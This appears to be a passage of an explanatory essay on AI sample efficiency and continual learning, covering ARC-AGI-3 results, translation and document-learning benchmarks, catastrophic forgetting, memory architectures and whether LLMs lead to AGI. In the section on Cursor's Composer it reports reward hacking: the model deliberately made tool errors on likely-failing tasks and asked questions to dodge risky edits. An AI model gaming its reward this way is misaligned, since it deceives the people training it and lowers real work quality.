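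ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run programs. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote a program to find routes. It then added programs to handle combat, model the patrols, and check its predictions against what happened. This resembles how a programmer would investigate an unknown system. But the human players had no scratch pad and could not run code, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of a model and its tools.

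### Few actions and a large bill

With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected models to need more actions than people even after they learned to finish the games. Kamradt described Astra's result as "effectively reaching human parity" in a comment that OpenAI published with the model.

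ARC Prize found that frontier models tend either to fail to understand a game or to play it about as efficiently as people. Astra's notes suggest how it plays efficiently. For each game, it invented a compact shorthand to record where objects were, which control moved what, and which steps came next. In one game, the note "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" recorded an ordered plan for two mechanisms, which Astra named after the numbers for their colours.

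Each action in the game is a unit of experience, so these results are directly relevant to sample efficiency. Within a game, Astra learned from less experience than the median successful player, but it used far more resources. A count of actions leaves out the thinking between them, and Astra may examine hundreds of possibilities before each move. Its 55 games cost $18,817, or about $342 each. ARC Prize paid people about $12.78 for each game they attempted and another $5 if they completed it, so the model cost roughly 19 times as much as a successful person. The two prices cover different things, since the fee to people mostly pays for their time, and the ratio will fall if computing gets cheaper.

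The count also leaves out everything before the first move, which Chollet's measure would include. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much practice with similar games Astra had.

### Practice on similar tasks

A sceptic could attribute much of the rise to training on similar games rather than to a better ability to learn. ARC Prize published 25 games in March, and a developer could have generated thousands like them for training. The hidden games would then be of a kind the model had already been trained on.

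Hidden test sets rule out the simpler explanation that models memorised the answers, because ARC Prize certifies scores on puzzles it has not published. But the hidden games have the same designers, grid and kinds of input as the public ones, so models could still have trained on very similar games. Five AI companies sponsored the development of ARC-AGI-3, which gives ARC Prize a financial tie to the kind of firms it tests, although it set up an academic panel to audit the certification process, which should limit any influence this has.

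There is some direct evidence that developers' training data include ARC material. In 2025 ARC Prize noticed that Gemini 3's reasoning referred to the standard ARC colours for the digits in a puzzle, although the prompt didn't mention colours. The colour convention must have been in the model's training data. The hidden puzzles therefore can't have been wholly unfamiliar to the model, though this doesn't show that the puzzles themselves were in the data.

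Small models can do well on ARC-AGI-1 by practicing on the same kind of puzzle. Cognizant trained a network with 75 million weights from scratch on ARC data alone. It solved about 76% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles after a little over four hours of training and testing on one chip. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small network for an hour and a half on the example pairs from all the puzzles, including those it would be tested on, and withheld only the test answers. Vakde notes that every concept needed in the evaluation puzzles also occurs in the training puzzles. Neither network can hold a conversation or add up a bill, so a high score on ARC-AGI-1 is weak evidence of general learning ability.

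The same networks did much worse on ARC-AGI-2, where Cognizant's solved about 17% and Vakde's 7%. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger report that a program without any neural network scored 13.33% on the public puzzles, at $0.000035 per puzzle, by searching for short programs that fit the examples. Narrow preparation on this scale falls far short of the 90% or more that frontier models reach. Frontier developers can afford far more preparation, so the comparison shows only that cheap preparation is not enough to reach those scores.

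Changing the harness without changing the weights tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score and raised Astra's from 62.7% to 99.9%. Part of what looked like an inability to learn was therefore an inability to remember earlier moves.

User complaints also cast doubt on how much a perfect score proves. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3, but people who used it for long jobs found that it paused to ask odd questions and repeated steps in loops, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). These reports are anecdotes, but they fit ARC Prize's description of the benchmark's limits. In its games, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect and each level has a definite end, neither of which is true of office work.

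People also draw on past experience when they learn a new task, so requiring that a task resemble nothing the learner has seen would rule them out too. Dubey and colleagues' players took eleven times longer when a game no longer looked like anything they knew. ARC Prize tries to make the comparison fair by building its games only from basic knowledge that everyone shares. If developers trained their models heavily on similar games, the models had an advantage over most of the 500 people, but only in how much relevant experience they had.

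### A language from one grammar book

Translation tests a different kind of learning, in which the model works from a long explanation. *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (Tanzer et al., 2023) tested models on Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. The models received material from a linguist's grammar, a word list and a set of translated sentences, then had to translate new sentences. One of the researchers learned Kalamang from the same material to provide a human baseline.

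The researchers scored translations with chrF, which measures how many short sequences of characters a translation shares with a reference, from 0 to 100.

| Direction | Best model | Human learner |
|---|---|---|
| Kalamang to English | 44.7 | 51.6 |
| English to Kalamang | 45.8 | 57.0 |

The models of 2023 could take in only parts of the book at once. A few months later, Google put the whole book into the context window of Gemini 1.5 Pro and reported that it translated English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same content. The comparison is loose because there was only one human learner. Still, a model with fixed weights and practically no prior knowledge of Kalamang produced usable translations.

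In 2024, Aycock and colleagues tested which part of the grammar book had helped. The book contains explanations, such as where the verb goes, and example sentences with translations. When they gave models one part without the other, almost all of the improvement came from the examples. They also trained a small conventional translation model on those sentences, and it did about as well as an LLM with the book. They got similar results for Nepali and Guarani. Grammatical information was more useful for other tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical.

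The models did learn something new, since they could not have translated the sentences without the material. But they seem to have matched new sentences to translated ones and made little use of the stated grammar rules. It is unclear how much people differ in this respect, because the human learner had both the rules and the examples, and nobody measured how well he would have done with the examples alone. The models in both studies are also several generations old.

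### Learning from supplied documents

CL-bench, which researchers at Tencent and Fudan University released in February 2026, tests whether models can learn from what they read. Experts wrote 500 sets of documents whose contents a model could not know from training, such as the laws of a fictional country, and 1,899 tasks that depend on them. Ten frontier models solved an average of 17.2% of the tasks, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. The models had more trouble when they had to infer a rule from data in the documents than when they could read the rule and apply it.

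These scores may make the models look much worse than they are, because a task counts as solved only if the answer meets every criterion on a checklist. There are 31,607 criteria, or about 17 per task. A model that met each criterion 90% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only 17% of the tasks ($0.9^{17} \approx 0.17$). In practice, failures cluster in certain tasks, so the models may have met fewer than 90% of the criteria. The models therefore seldom applied new material without a mistake, but they may still have learned most of it. Comparing them with people would require people's scores under the same rule.

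All ten models also predate the first to score above 10% on ARC-AGI-3, so the results can't show what models are unable to do in December 2026.

### Other invented worlds

Two studies compared people and models on invented worlds outside the ARC series, with differing results. Warrier and colleagues' *Benchmarking World-Model Learning* (2025) let 517 people and three frontier models explore 43 small grid worlds with no goal or reward. They then had to predict a hidden part of a scene, plan a route to a target, or notice that a rule had changed. People did better than the models, and more computation helped the models in only some of the worlds. The design is useful because a player can sometimes finish a level without understanding it, but can hardly notice a changed rule without knowing the old one. However, the study is dated because it predates the rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3.

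*DiG-bench* (2026) tests discovery in text-based games. It also converts five of ARC-AGI-3's public games from grids to short strings of text, to see how much of the benchmark's difficulty comes from interpreting pictures. People needed fewer steps than the models in the original games, but not in the text versions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored below 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3, won some of the text versions without being told the rules.

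Five games are a small sample, and the researchers concede that the text copies are inexact because some of the puzzles are inherently spatial. Text may also have made the games harder for people, who are used to seeing a whole board at a glance. But the result suggests that the low scores of March 2026 were partly due to trouble seeing a 64 by 64 grid, and that the models were already better at working out unknown rules than those scores indicated.

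### What is left of the claim

LLMs can learn some new tasks from a few examples. They solve most ARC-AGI-2 puzzles this way, and do so more often than the average person. They can also discover rules without being told them in small worlds with fixed rules and a definite goal.

Whether models need more experience than people now depends on how experience is counted. Within an ARC-AGI-3 game, the best models need fewer actions than the median successful human player, though they use a great deal of computation to do so. In training, however, they have read thousands of times more words than a child hears.

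Models may still learn only tasks that resemble their training. The results weaken this explanation, because models now learn tasks that resemble their training only loosely. Refuting it would require a full account of what the developers trained on, or success on a kind of task that nobody could have prepared for. ARC Prize is considering how to test open-ended innovation, where no designer has fixed the goal in advance, and Case and Danger give that as the subject of ARC-AGI-4.

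None of these tests measures whether a model keeps what it learns. Astra's weights did not change over the 55 games. A person who had played them all would probably be a better player by the end, and would still remember some of the games a month later.

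## Whether models can keep what they learn after training

Continual learning means acquiring new knowledge and skills over time and keeping them without losing old ones, which is different from solving an unfamiliar task once.

To measure continual learning, researchers teach a model several tasks in a row and retest it on all of them as it goes. If $a_{i,j}$ is the score on task $j$ after the model has learned task $i$, and $T$ is the last task, then

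$$\text{acquired}_j = a_{j,j} - a_{j-1,j} \qquad \text{forgotten}_j = a_{j,j} - a_{T,j}$$

Suppose a model's score on tax questions rises from 40% to 70% after training on tax law, then falls to 55% after training on medicine. The model gained 30 points, then lost 15 of them to forgetting. AI Engineer uses the term "catastrophic forgetting" only for severe losses that follow later learning, so a drop of a point or two would not count.

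Perfect retention isn't always desirable. In *To Retain or to Adapt?*, Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues (2026) question the usual assumption that a lifelong learner should end up like a model trained on all its tasks at once. If a firm stops quoting prices net of tax, an assistant that keeps applying the old rule will get the price wrong in every offer.

### How new training damages old skills

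A neural network uses many of the same weights for different tasks, so changing them to improve one task can harm another. For example, suppose a network computes $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and both weights are 1. Its old task is to turn the input (1, 1) into 2, which it does correctly. Its new task is to turn (1, 0) into 3, but it produces 1.

Training on the new task raises $w_1$ to 3 but leaves $w_2$ unchanged, because the input to $w_2$ is zero and changing that weight would not reduce the error. The new task's answer is now right, but the old task also uses $w_1$, so its answer has gone from 2 to 4.

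| Training | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Old task (should be 2) | New task (should be 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old task only | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Then the new task only | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Then the new task, with a penalty for moving weights | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Both tasks mixed together | 3 | −1 | 2 | 3 |

The network could have handled both tasks, since weights of 3 and −1 solve them both. Training on the new task could not reach those weights because the loss counted only the new task's errors. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* explains that, in networks generally, nothing in the new training pushes the weights to preserve old abilities.

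Mixing old examples in with the new ones, known as replay, solves the problem here. But a developer has to keep the old examples and pay to train on them again. The penalty in the table is a simple version of elastic weight consolidation, which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2017. Their method minimises

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}})^2$$

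where $F_i$ estimates how much the old task depends on weight $i$, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, the old task depends equally on both weights, so the penalty resists the change to $w_1$ that the new task needs. The result is an error of 1 on each task. Researchers call this conflict the stability–plasticity dilemma. A network that changes easily forgets, and one that resists change can't learn.

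Large models forget less than the example suggests. Developers train an LLM in successive stages on very different material, and Lampinen's *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026) points out that this training could not work if each stage erased what the model had learned in the one before. He cites evidence that wider networks forget less, partly because updates for different tasks overlap less in them, and that pretraining reduces forgetting further. An ability that seems lost may also remain in the network, and retraining only the output layers can recover it.

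Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, however, mentions evidence that larger LLMs may forget more. Both findings could be right, because a larger model often starts with higher scores, which can fall further.

### Fast and slow memory in the brain

People forget too, but learning to drive doesn't make them forget how to swim. A long-standing theory attributes this to two memory systems that learn at different speeds. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, can store an event after a single experience. It stores memories in patterns of neurons that overlap relatively little, so a new memory mostly leaves the others intact. The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, slowly learns what many experiences have in common.

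According to the theory, the hippocampus later replays its memories to the neocortex, mixed with older ones, so the neocortex learns from something like the last row of the table instead of the second. Henry Molaison's amnesia fits this account. A surgeon had removed much of his hippocampus on both sides, but he kept many memories from long before the operation. Yet he also got better over several days at tracing a star he could see only in a mirror, while denying each day that he had done it before, so a brain can retain some skills without the hippocampus.

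An LLM's weights resemble the slow system, and its context window resembles the fast one because it takes in new material at once. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that the missing part is a pathway from the window to the weights. Lampinen warns against copying this division too literally, because connections between neurons change over periods from milliseconds to a lifetime, and the brain has no sharp boundary like the one between a model's context and its weights.

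### The employee who improves with practice

In June 2025, Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, made the best-known case that models' inability to keep what they learn after training is a major obstacle to AGI. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to make LLMs useful for producing his show, including tidying transcripts and choosing clips. He rated their work 5 out of 10, but his main complaint was that it did not improve. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things about what he and his audience liked. A model could pick up some of his taste during a session but lost it when the session ended.

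Patel compares the situation to teaching the saxophone through written instructions. A student tries once and makes a mistake. The teacher sends her away, writes down what went wrong and gives the instructions to the next student, who has never played either. No student will learn to play this way, however often the teacher rewrites the instructions.

The comparison is unfair to LLMs in one respect, because each new session starts with a capable model rather than a beginner. Much office knowledge, such as the rule about net prices, can also be written down. The comparison better describes an editor's sense of timing, which neither Patel nor his editors could fully put into words.

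Jerry Tworek, a former OpenAI researcher who worked on the company's reasoning models, said on a podcast that models don't have a very good way to update their internal knowledge when they fail, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes*. He would not call a system AGI unless it could work through difficulties and get itself unstuck.

Reinforcement learning uses failed attempts, but often only by comparing them with successful ones. A model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 90% chance of failing 100 times in a row ($0.999^{100}$). When every attempt gets the same reward of zero, common training methods have nothing to compare, and the weights don't change. A person who fails 100 times usually learns something about the problem. Within a session, a model can inspect an error message and try something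 else, so Tworek's point applies mainly to lasting changes.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded to such worries in the summer of 2025 by saying the company had some evidence that continual learning was easier than it looked. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that 2026 would bring a satisfying solution. Neither man described the evidence in these remarks, which Transformer reported, and their company benefits from optimism about its technology.

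In a more detailed reply to Patel, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt says he thinks people learn on the job mostly by noticing when something went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but he thinks these are differences of degree and are shrinking. He also suspects that ordinary fine-tuning (further training of the weights on chosen examples) with some reinforcement learning would have solved Patel's podcast problems if anyone had sold it in an easy-to-use form. On many other tasks, he says, models fail for reasons unrelated to learning on the job. For example, a software agent that gets confused within three hours fails long before six months of experience would matter.

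*Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* reproduces a later argument of Patel's about the money AI companies spend on training models in specific skills, such as web browsing and Excel. If models will soon learn on the job, he argues, this spending is pointless, and if they won't, AGI isn't close. But employers who can train staff still prefer applicants who know Excel, and a model that starts with related skills should need less practice to learn another. The spending shows that companies want useful products now, but it is weak evidence of how soon they expect models to learn by themselves.

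### Keeping experience as text

The remedy already in wide use leaves the weights alone and stores experience as text. If the context window were long enough, a model could simply keep everything that had happened since its first day at work. An agent that produces 50,000 tokens an hour fills a window of 1 million tokens in 20 hours:

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{50{,}000} = 20$$

In practice, the context window fills sooner, because instructions, documents and tool results also take up space. Six months of 40-hour weeks would produce 52 million tokens, enough to fill the window 52 times.

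A longer window also needs more memory. To avoid recomputing earlier text, a model stores numbers for every token in a KV cache. In Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion weights, the cache takes about 0.33 megabytes per token at standard precision. For one agent, a million tokens would take 328 gigabytes, and the six months about 17 terabytes. Newer designs store much less per token, but the total still grows as the agent works.

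Companies have lengthened context windows before, and Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* takes seriously the possibility that they will eventually hold six months of experience. Patel objects that people learn by compressing their experience rather than keeping a full record of it, and he thinks this compression helps them apply it to new cases.

When the context window is full, the software has to drop or summarize some of its contents. Patel found that the coding agent Claude Code would sometimes undo an improvement that he and the agent had worked hard on, because the summary had left out the reason for it. Even if each summary has a 95% chance of keeping a particular detail, the detail has only about a 7% chance of surviving 52 summaries ($0.95^{52}$).

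An agent can avoid repeated summarising by saving notes in files. With retrieval, software turns each saved passage into an embedding, finds the passages closest in meaning to the current request and adds them to the context window. The store can grow without limit, but the model benefits only if the search finds the right note and the model gives it the right weight. In an example from *Prosaic Continual Learning*, Kimi K2.5 gave too much weight to a note about apples and always brought it up, however irrelevant, while Claude ignored it. According to the post, notes and summaries should become quite useful over 2026 and 2027 as models get better at using them.

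Early testers of GPT-6 Astra at the newsletter Latent Space reported that it stayed coherent over billions of tokens in a single thread, though this was an impression rather than a measurement. That many tokens would fill the model's context window at least a thousand times, but such counts can include text that a model rereads at every step.

### Ten rounds of an obscure board game

Epoch AI has measured whether models improve through practice with notes. In its benchmark, an agent repeatedly plays the opening part of Earthborne Rangers, a card-based wilderness game with 21 objectives. Epoch AI chose the game because few people know it, so models are unlikely to have memorised good play, and because it requires little spatial reasoning. Only the last rounds count, so the agent can use the earlier ones to learn.

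In July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) found no improvement over as many as 30 rounds. Much of the skill lies in avoiding fatigue, which uses up the player's cards and ends the day early. An expert takes about 0.6 points of fatigue a turn, and a player choosing at random takes 3.5. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 took 2.1 and didn't learn to do better. They also tried few of the possible decks of cards, despite having plenty of rounds to experiment. When Epoch AI gave the models a guide written by an experienced player, they completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, so they had trouble using good advice as well as writing it. A more explicit guide later helped more.

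Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* defines a model's learning score as the difference between its result after ten rounds and its result when it gets only two. In July these scores were zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained 5 objectives from the extra practice in one experimental setting, and other frontier models had gained 2 to 3. The models' weights were fixed throughout, so the improvement came from notes and summaries.

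A high final score is weaker evidence of learning. GPT-6 Astra completed every objective in more than half its attempts, but only by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch AI then banned. The best human player had used the card too. Epoch AI reports that, since Astra's release, frontier models have on average scored higher than its median human player and have occasionally matched its best.

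The benchmark also shows that a longer window isn't always better. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher with compaction at 250,000 tokens than with a window several times longer, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. The auditors Epoch AI hired found that the agents' notes were often contradictory and full of irrelevant anecdotes, and argued that the set-up held the models back. Epoch AI agreed that it probably doesn't measure the most the models can do.

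More practice did not help much either, so Epoch AI dropped its 18-round runs in September. Those runs came before the October results, so newer models may benefit more from the extra rounds. People can need dozens of rounds to master the game.

### Training the weights on new material

Fine-tuning on new material puts knowledge where it no longer takes up space in the context window. The cheapest common form, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original weights and trains a small addition:

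$$W' = W + BA$$

Here $W$ is a table of weights, and $A$ and $B$ are much thinner tables. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. If $A$ and $B$ have a width of 16, they contain 131,072 weights in total, or 0.8% as many. Transformer says a LoRA addition takes up about as much storage as a short phone video, so a company could store one for each customer. Removing the addition restores the original model, but while active it can interfere with the model's older skills.

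In 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta measured how much small language models forgot when they learned new facts. The models' score on a separate set of general questions fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning and by 71% after fine-tuning with LoRA. The researchers then used a network with a large bank of memory slots and updated only the slots that the new facts activated much more strongly than ordinary text did. These models learned as much, but their score on the general questions fell by only 11%. This is the clearest evidence that much forgetting is avoidable, though it comes from small models learning isolated facts, and an 11% loss after each round of training would soon add up to a serious one.

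**Test-time training** avoids the problem by discarding the new weights after each task. In 2024 Akyürek and colleagues applied it to the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. For each puzzle, their program made practice problems from the few example pairs by hiding one pair's answer and using the other pairs as examples. It made more by rotating and reflecting the grids, then trained a LoRA addition on them before attempting the real question. An 8-billion-weight model solved 53% of the public evaluation puzzles, up to six times as many as without this step. Combined with a system that writes programs, it solved 61.9%, about the average human score. The method improves learning within a task, but each puzzle starts from the original weights, so the model keeps nothing it learned from earlier ones.

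SEAL, which Zweiger, Pari and colleagues at MIT introduced in 2025, makes lasting changes to a model's weights. The model reads a passage and writes its own training material, usually a list of statements that follow from the text. A program fine-tunes the model on this material, then tests it with questions about the passage, which the model can no longer see. The model learns to write better material by training on the examples that raised its score.

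The researchers tested a 7-billion-weight model. Without further training, it answered 32.7% of the questions, and training on the passage itself raised this only to 33.5%. Training on material the model wrote without practice raised it to 39.7%. SEAL raised it to 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% achieved with material from the much larger GPT-4.1. This gain is substantial, but the model still missed more than half the questions, all of which a reader could answer with the passage open. When the researchers taught it one passage after another, its accuracy on earlier ones declined. Each trial of new material also took 30 to 45 seconds of computing, which is far too slow for learning from every conversation.

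Another approach moves knowledge from the context into the weights. Suppose a copy of the model has the rule about net prices in its window and a second copy does not. Training adjusts the second copy until it gives the same probabilities as the first:

$$\min_\theta\; D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid \text{rule}, x)\big)$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ, and $x$ is a request for an offer. The target comes from the model itself, so the weights don't have to change much. In January 2026 Shenfeld and colleagues reported that a version of this method that trains the model on its own attempts taught new skills better than ordinary fine-tuning, with much less forgetting. One model learned several skills one after another without losing the earlier ones.

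Lampinen thinks this is an effective way to put skills into the weights, but doubts that a company can do it for every conversation. He also thinks forgetting is no longer the main problem. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster and may understand the old ones better as a result. Language models have trained on an enormous number of tasks and still don't reliably get this benefit in a new field.

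### Networks with several memory speeds

Some researchers at Google want to build faster and slower memories into the network itself. Titans, a design they published in December 2024, adds a small memory network $M$ whose weights change while the model reads. The main network turns each piece of text into a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$, and the memory tries to produce the value from the key. Its error determines how much it changes:

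$$S_t = \eta_t S_{t-1} - \theta_t \nabla \lVert M_{t-1}(k_t) - v_t \rVert^2 \qquad M_t = (1-\alpha_t)M_{t-1} + S_t$$

The update $S_t$ is large when the text is surprising, meaning the memory predicted it badly. The term with $\eta_t$ carries some of that surprise over to the next few tokens, since what follows an unexpected event often matters too. The term with $\alpha_t$ makes old content fade. If $\alpha_t$ stayed at 0.01, only about 37% of a memory's strength would remain after 100 tokens ($0.99^{100}$), so the network learns to raise and lower $\alpha_t$ as it reads.

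The memory has a fixed size, so it doesn't grow with the text as the KV cache does. The researchers reported that Titans could handle more than 2 million tokens. But a fixed memory can't hold unlimited detail. The tests also used models with fewer than a billion weights, and measured recall within one long text, not whether the model kept anything for the next one.

Nested Learning, from November 2025, extends the idea to a range of update speeds. Some parts of the network update often and track the immediate context, others update less often and capture more stable patterns, and the deepest layers hardly change. According to IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, Google's prototype, Hope, predicted text better than a standard transformer, was more accurate on common-sense questions, and was better than some rival designs at finding a detail in a long text. Gabe Goodhart, an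 AI architect at IBM, said the results didn't solve forgetting but suggested that spreading updates over several speeds reduces interference. Such gains in small models are encouraging, but many designs that help small models bring little benefit at the size of a frontier model.

### Products that learn from their users

At least one widely used product already updates its model's weights from use. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its own coding model, Composer, on how programmers respond to its suggestions. Daily Dose of Data Science dates the company's description of the system to March 2026. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a training cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, converts users' reactions into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. It then checks the new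 version for significant regressions and releases it if the results are good.

In a comparison involving users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. Jackson and colleagues give no figures for forgetting, but they report that Composer found ways to earn rewards without doing better work. At first the system ignored attempts in which the model used a tool incorrectly, so the model learned to make such errors more often on tasks it was likely to fail. Later the model avoided risky edits by asking questions, because it lost no reward for code it hadn't written.

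Composer comes closer to continual learning than a chatbot with notes, but it learns from all its users together. It doesn't retain why a particular programmer rejected a change, and Cursor was still exploring versions for individual organisations. Datawizz (2026) launched a product in January that turns a business's own usage data into fine-tuning data, but the announcement contains no results. The product runs checks before each update and lets the customer decide how often to train, so it is closer to frequent retraining than to an assistant that learns as it works.

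Companies have reasons to keep weights fixed even if the technical problems become manageable. Goodhart points out that a model that keeps learning could behave differently for different users, and Transformer adds that malicious users could teach it to be racist. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) describes another difficulty, which is that many safety methods assume a single model that doesn't change. Frontier models therefore don't learn from their users partly because of business decisions, so the absence of such learning is weak evidence of what LLMs could do.

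### Douglas's prediction for 2026

Douglas did not define a "satisfying" solution, so whether the prediction came true depends on the standard used. Patel's standard is an AI video editor that understands its employer after six months as well as a human editor would. By that standard, the prediction looks wrong with less than a month of the year left. The leading companies still sell models with fixed weights, and no published method has been shown to let a large model learn many skills from ordinary work over months without serious forgetting.

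Douglas was partly right by a looser standard that counts any improvement lasting from one attempt to the next. Frontier models did not measurably benefit from practice at Earthborne Rangers in July, but clearly did in October. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench*, which tracks agents through long tasks with feedback, finds that their learning speed has roughly doubled every three months across model generations. Both results concern learning from text within a long run, and neither tests what a model retains in a different job.

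Patel's forecast from December 2025 has held up better so far. He expected AI companies to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning. He thought it would be real progress, but that human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, had given even odds that models would learn flexibly on the job by the end of 2028, because he expects AI systems to speed up the research.

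The evidence covers much shorter periods than the ones in dispute. One round of Epoch AI's game takes an experienced person 2 to 4 hours, so ten rounds take 20 to 40 hours, or about a week of work. An employer can't tell much from a new employee's first week about how good she will be at the job after six months.

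## Whether large language models can lead to AGI

The evidence on learning and memory makes it possible to state the sceptic's argument more exactly:

1. Any AGI must learn new skills about as efficiently as people do.
2. LLMs cannot learn that efficiently.
3. Nothing that would fix this is still an LLM.
4. Therefore LLMs are not a path to AGI.

The sceptics' argument depends on a claim they rarely state, that developers cannot fix the weakness and still have an LLM. If developers could, today's failures would show only that the work is unfinished. The conclusion also depends on what "path" means.

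### Three senses of "path"

Developers could reach AGI just by making LLMs larger and training them longer. LLMs could also be a necessary component of an AGI but not enough by themselves, like the petrol engine in the aeroplane the Wright brothers flew in 1903. Or LLMs could be a tool for finding whatever is missing. The Wrights used a wind tunnel as such a tool, testing some 200 wing shapes in it to learn how to build an aeroplane that would fly.

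If the four steps are sound, they show only that LLMs are not enough for AGI by themselves. A model that learns slowly could still supply language and general knowledge to a system that learns fast, or write the code for experiments that lead to such a system.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and the best-known sceptic, has been associated with both a weak and a strong claim about the limits of LLMs. Transformer quotes him making the weaker claim before he left Meta: "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." Anthropic's Dario Amodei could agree with this if "just" excludes reinforcement learning. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, attributes the stronger claim to LeCun, that LLMs are a dead end. To establish this, he would also have to show that LLMs are useless both as a component of AGI and as a research tool.

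### What still counts as an LLM

On a strict definition, an LLM is a network trained only to predict text, as GPT-3 was. The premise about fixes is then easy to defend, because almost any change turns an LLM into something else. But the argument no longer applies to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, whose models all went through reinforcement learning. A loose definition counts any machine that contains a language model, including a household robot that uses one to understand speech, which makes the premise almost automatically false.

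Ordinary usage is somewhere between the two. People call a network an LLM if it first learned to predict text and still relies on most of what it learned that way.

| Change | Effect on the trained weights | Still an LLM? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | Adjusts them before release | Yes |
| Tools and saved notes | None | The model is, but the whole system is more than an LLM |
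| Regular updates from use, as with Cursor's Composer | Adjusts them after release | Yes |
| A fast memory inside the network, as in Titans | Requires a new network, which still learns to predict text | Probably |
| LeCun's alternative, JEPA | Requires a new network, which learns to predict something other than text | No |

Tools are the most disputed case. An accountant who uses a spreadsheet still gets the credit for her judgement. By the same reasoning, a model that writes its own notes and programs deserves most of the credit for what it does with them. If the harness contained a hand-written strategy for each game, a programmer would have done much of the work.

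Whether a result supports sceptics of LLMs can depend on whether the system that achieved it is classed as an LLM. When OpenAI's o3 did well on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, Chollet called it a breakthrough and speculated that it searched through possible chains of reasoning, which would make it more than a plain LLM. An OpenAI researcher described its predecessor, o1, as "just" an LLM trained with reinforcement learning. If Chollet is right, sceptics can cite o3 in support of their view, but if the researcher's description also fits o3, the result counts against them.

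Most remedies for forgetting keep a model's trained weights and adjust them, so if one of these succeeded, the result would be an LLM that learns. No remedy yet lets a large model learn for months as an employee does, so a sceptic can reasonably predict that a successful one will need a different kind of network. That prediction is weaker than the premise that no LLM could ever learn this way.

### Whether AGI needs to learn as people do

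Requiring AGI to learn like a human is partly a choice of definition, since OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by performance alone. The requirement may also be unnecessary in practice, because a model doesn't need to learn a task on the job if training has already covered it.

Slow learning is also less of a drawback for software than for people, because every copy of a model shares what one training run achieved. Suppose a model needs 10,000 times as much practice as a person to learn bookkeeping. If a million businesses then use it, each business's share of that practice is a hundredth of what one person needs. A company could therefore sell the model at a profit, even though a person who learned that slowly would be unemployable.

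The calculation works only for skills that many customers need. No developer will train a model on how one firm's founder likes her reports, yet much ordinary work depends on such local knowledge. Suppose one step in ten of a job requires something known only inside the firm. A task with 20 steps then has only a 12% chance of needing none of it ($0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$). A model with broad skills could therefore do 90% of the steps and still need help to finish most tasks of that length.

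Written notes can supply some of this knowledge, such as the rule about net prices. They are less useful for things that employees know but can't easily put into words. Nobody has measured how much most jobs depend on each kind of knowledge. AGI defined by results might therefore not need human-like learning, but the objection doesn't establish that it could do most work without it.

### How to count a learner's experience

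The claim that LLMs learn inefficiently is stronger if training is counted than if only learning after release is counted. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports warnings from independent researchers that GPT-6 Astra's record scores depend on heavy prompt optimisation rather than general intelligence. But even with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which runs all models the same way, the best ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 0.50% in March to 62.7% in September. Prompt optimisation can't explain most of that rise, though undisclosed training on similar games might.

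In a February 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei placed pretraining somewhere between human evolution and a person's own learning, and objected to treating it as the equivalent of childhood. If the trillions of tokens a model trains on partly replace what evolution gave a child's brain, comparing them with the words one child hears is unfair.

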